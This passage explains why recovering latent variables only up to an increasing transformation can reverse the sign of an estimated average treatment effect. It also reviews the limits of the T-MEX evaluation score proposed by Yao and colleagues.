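Whether the recovered variables are enough to estimate a causal effect depends on the calculation. A researcher can adjust for differences in height and width between two groups by using area and height-to-width ratio instead, because objects that match on one pair also match on the other. But getting an average treatment effect right requires the outcome on its original scale, which invariance alone doesn't recover. Suppose the true outcome is 0 or 10 with equal chance for treated cases and always 6 for untreated ones, so the effect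 is 5 − 6 = −1. An encoder that returns the cube of the outcome has identified it up to an increasing function, but the averages are now 500 and 216, so the treatment seems to raise the outcome.

Yao and colleagues also propose a score, T-MEX, for data in which the true variables are known. For each output and each latent variable, a statistical test checks whether the output still depends on that variable given all the other latent variables. The score counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. Even a perfect encoder won't always score zero, because when there is no dependence, a test at the 5% level still finds one up to 5% of the time. The score also ignores scale, so an encoder that returned the cube of the outcome could pass every test and still produce an estimated treatment effect with the wrong sign.
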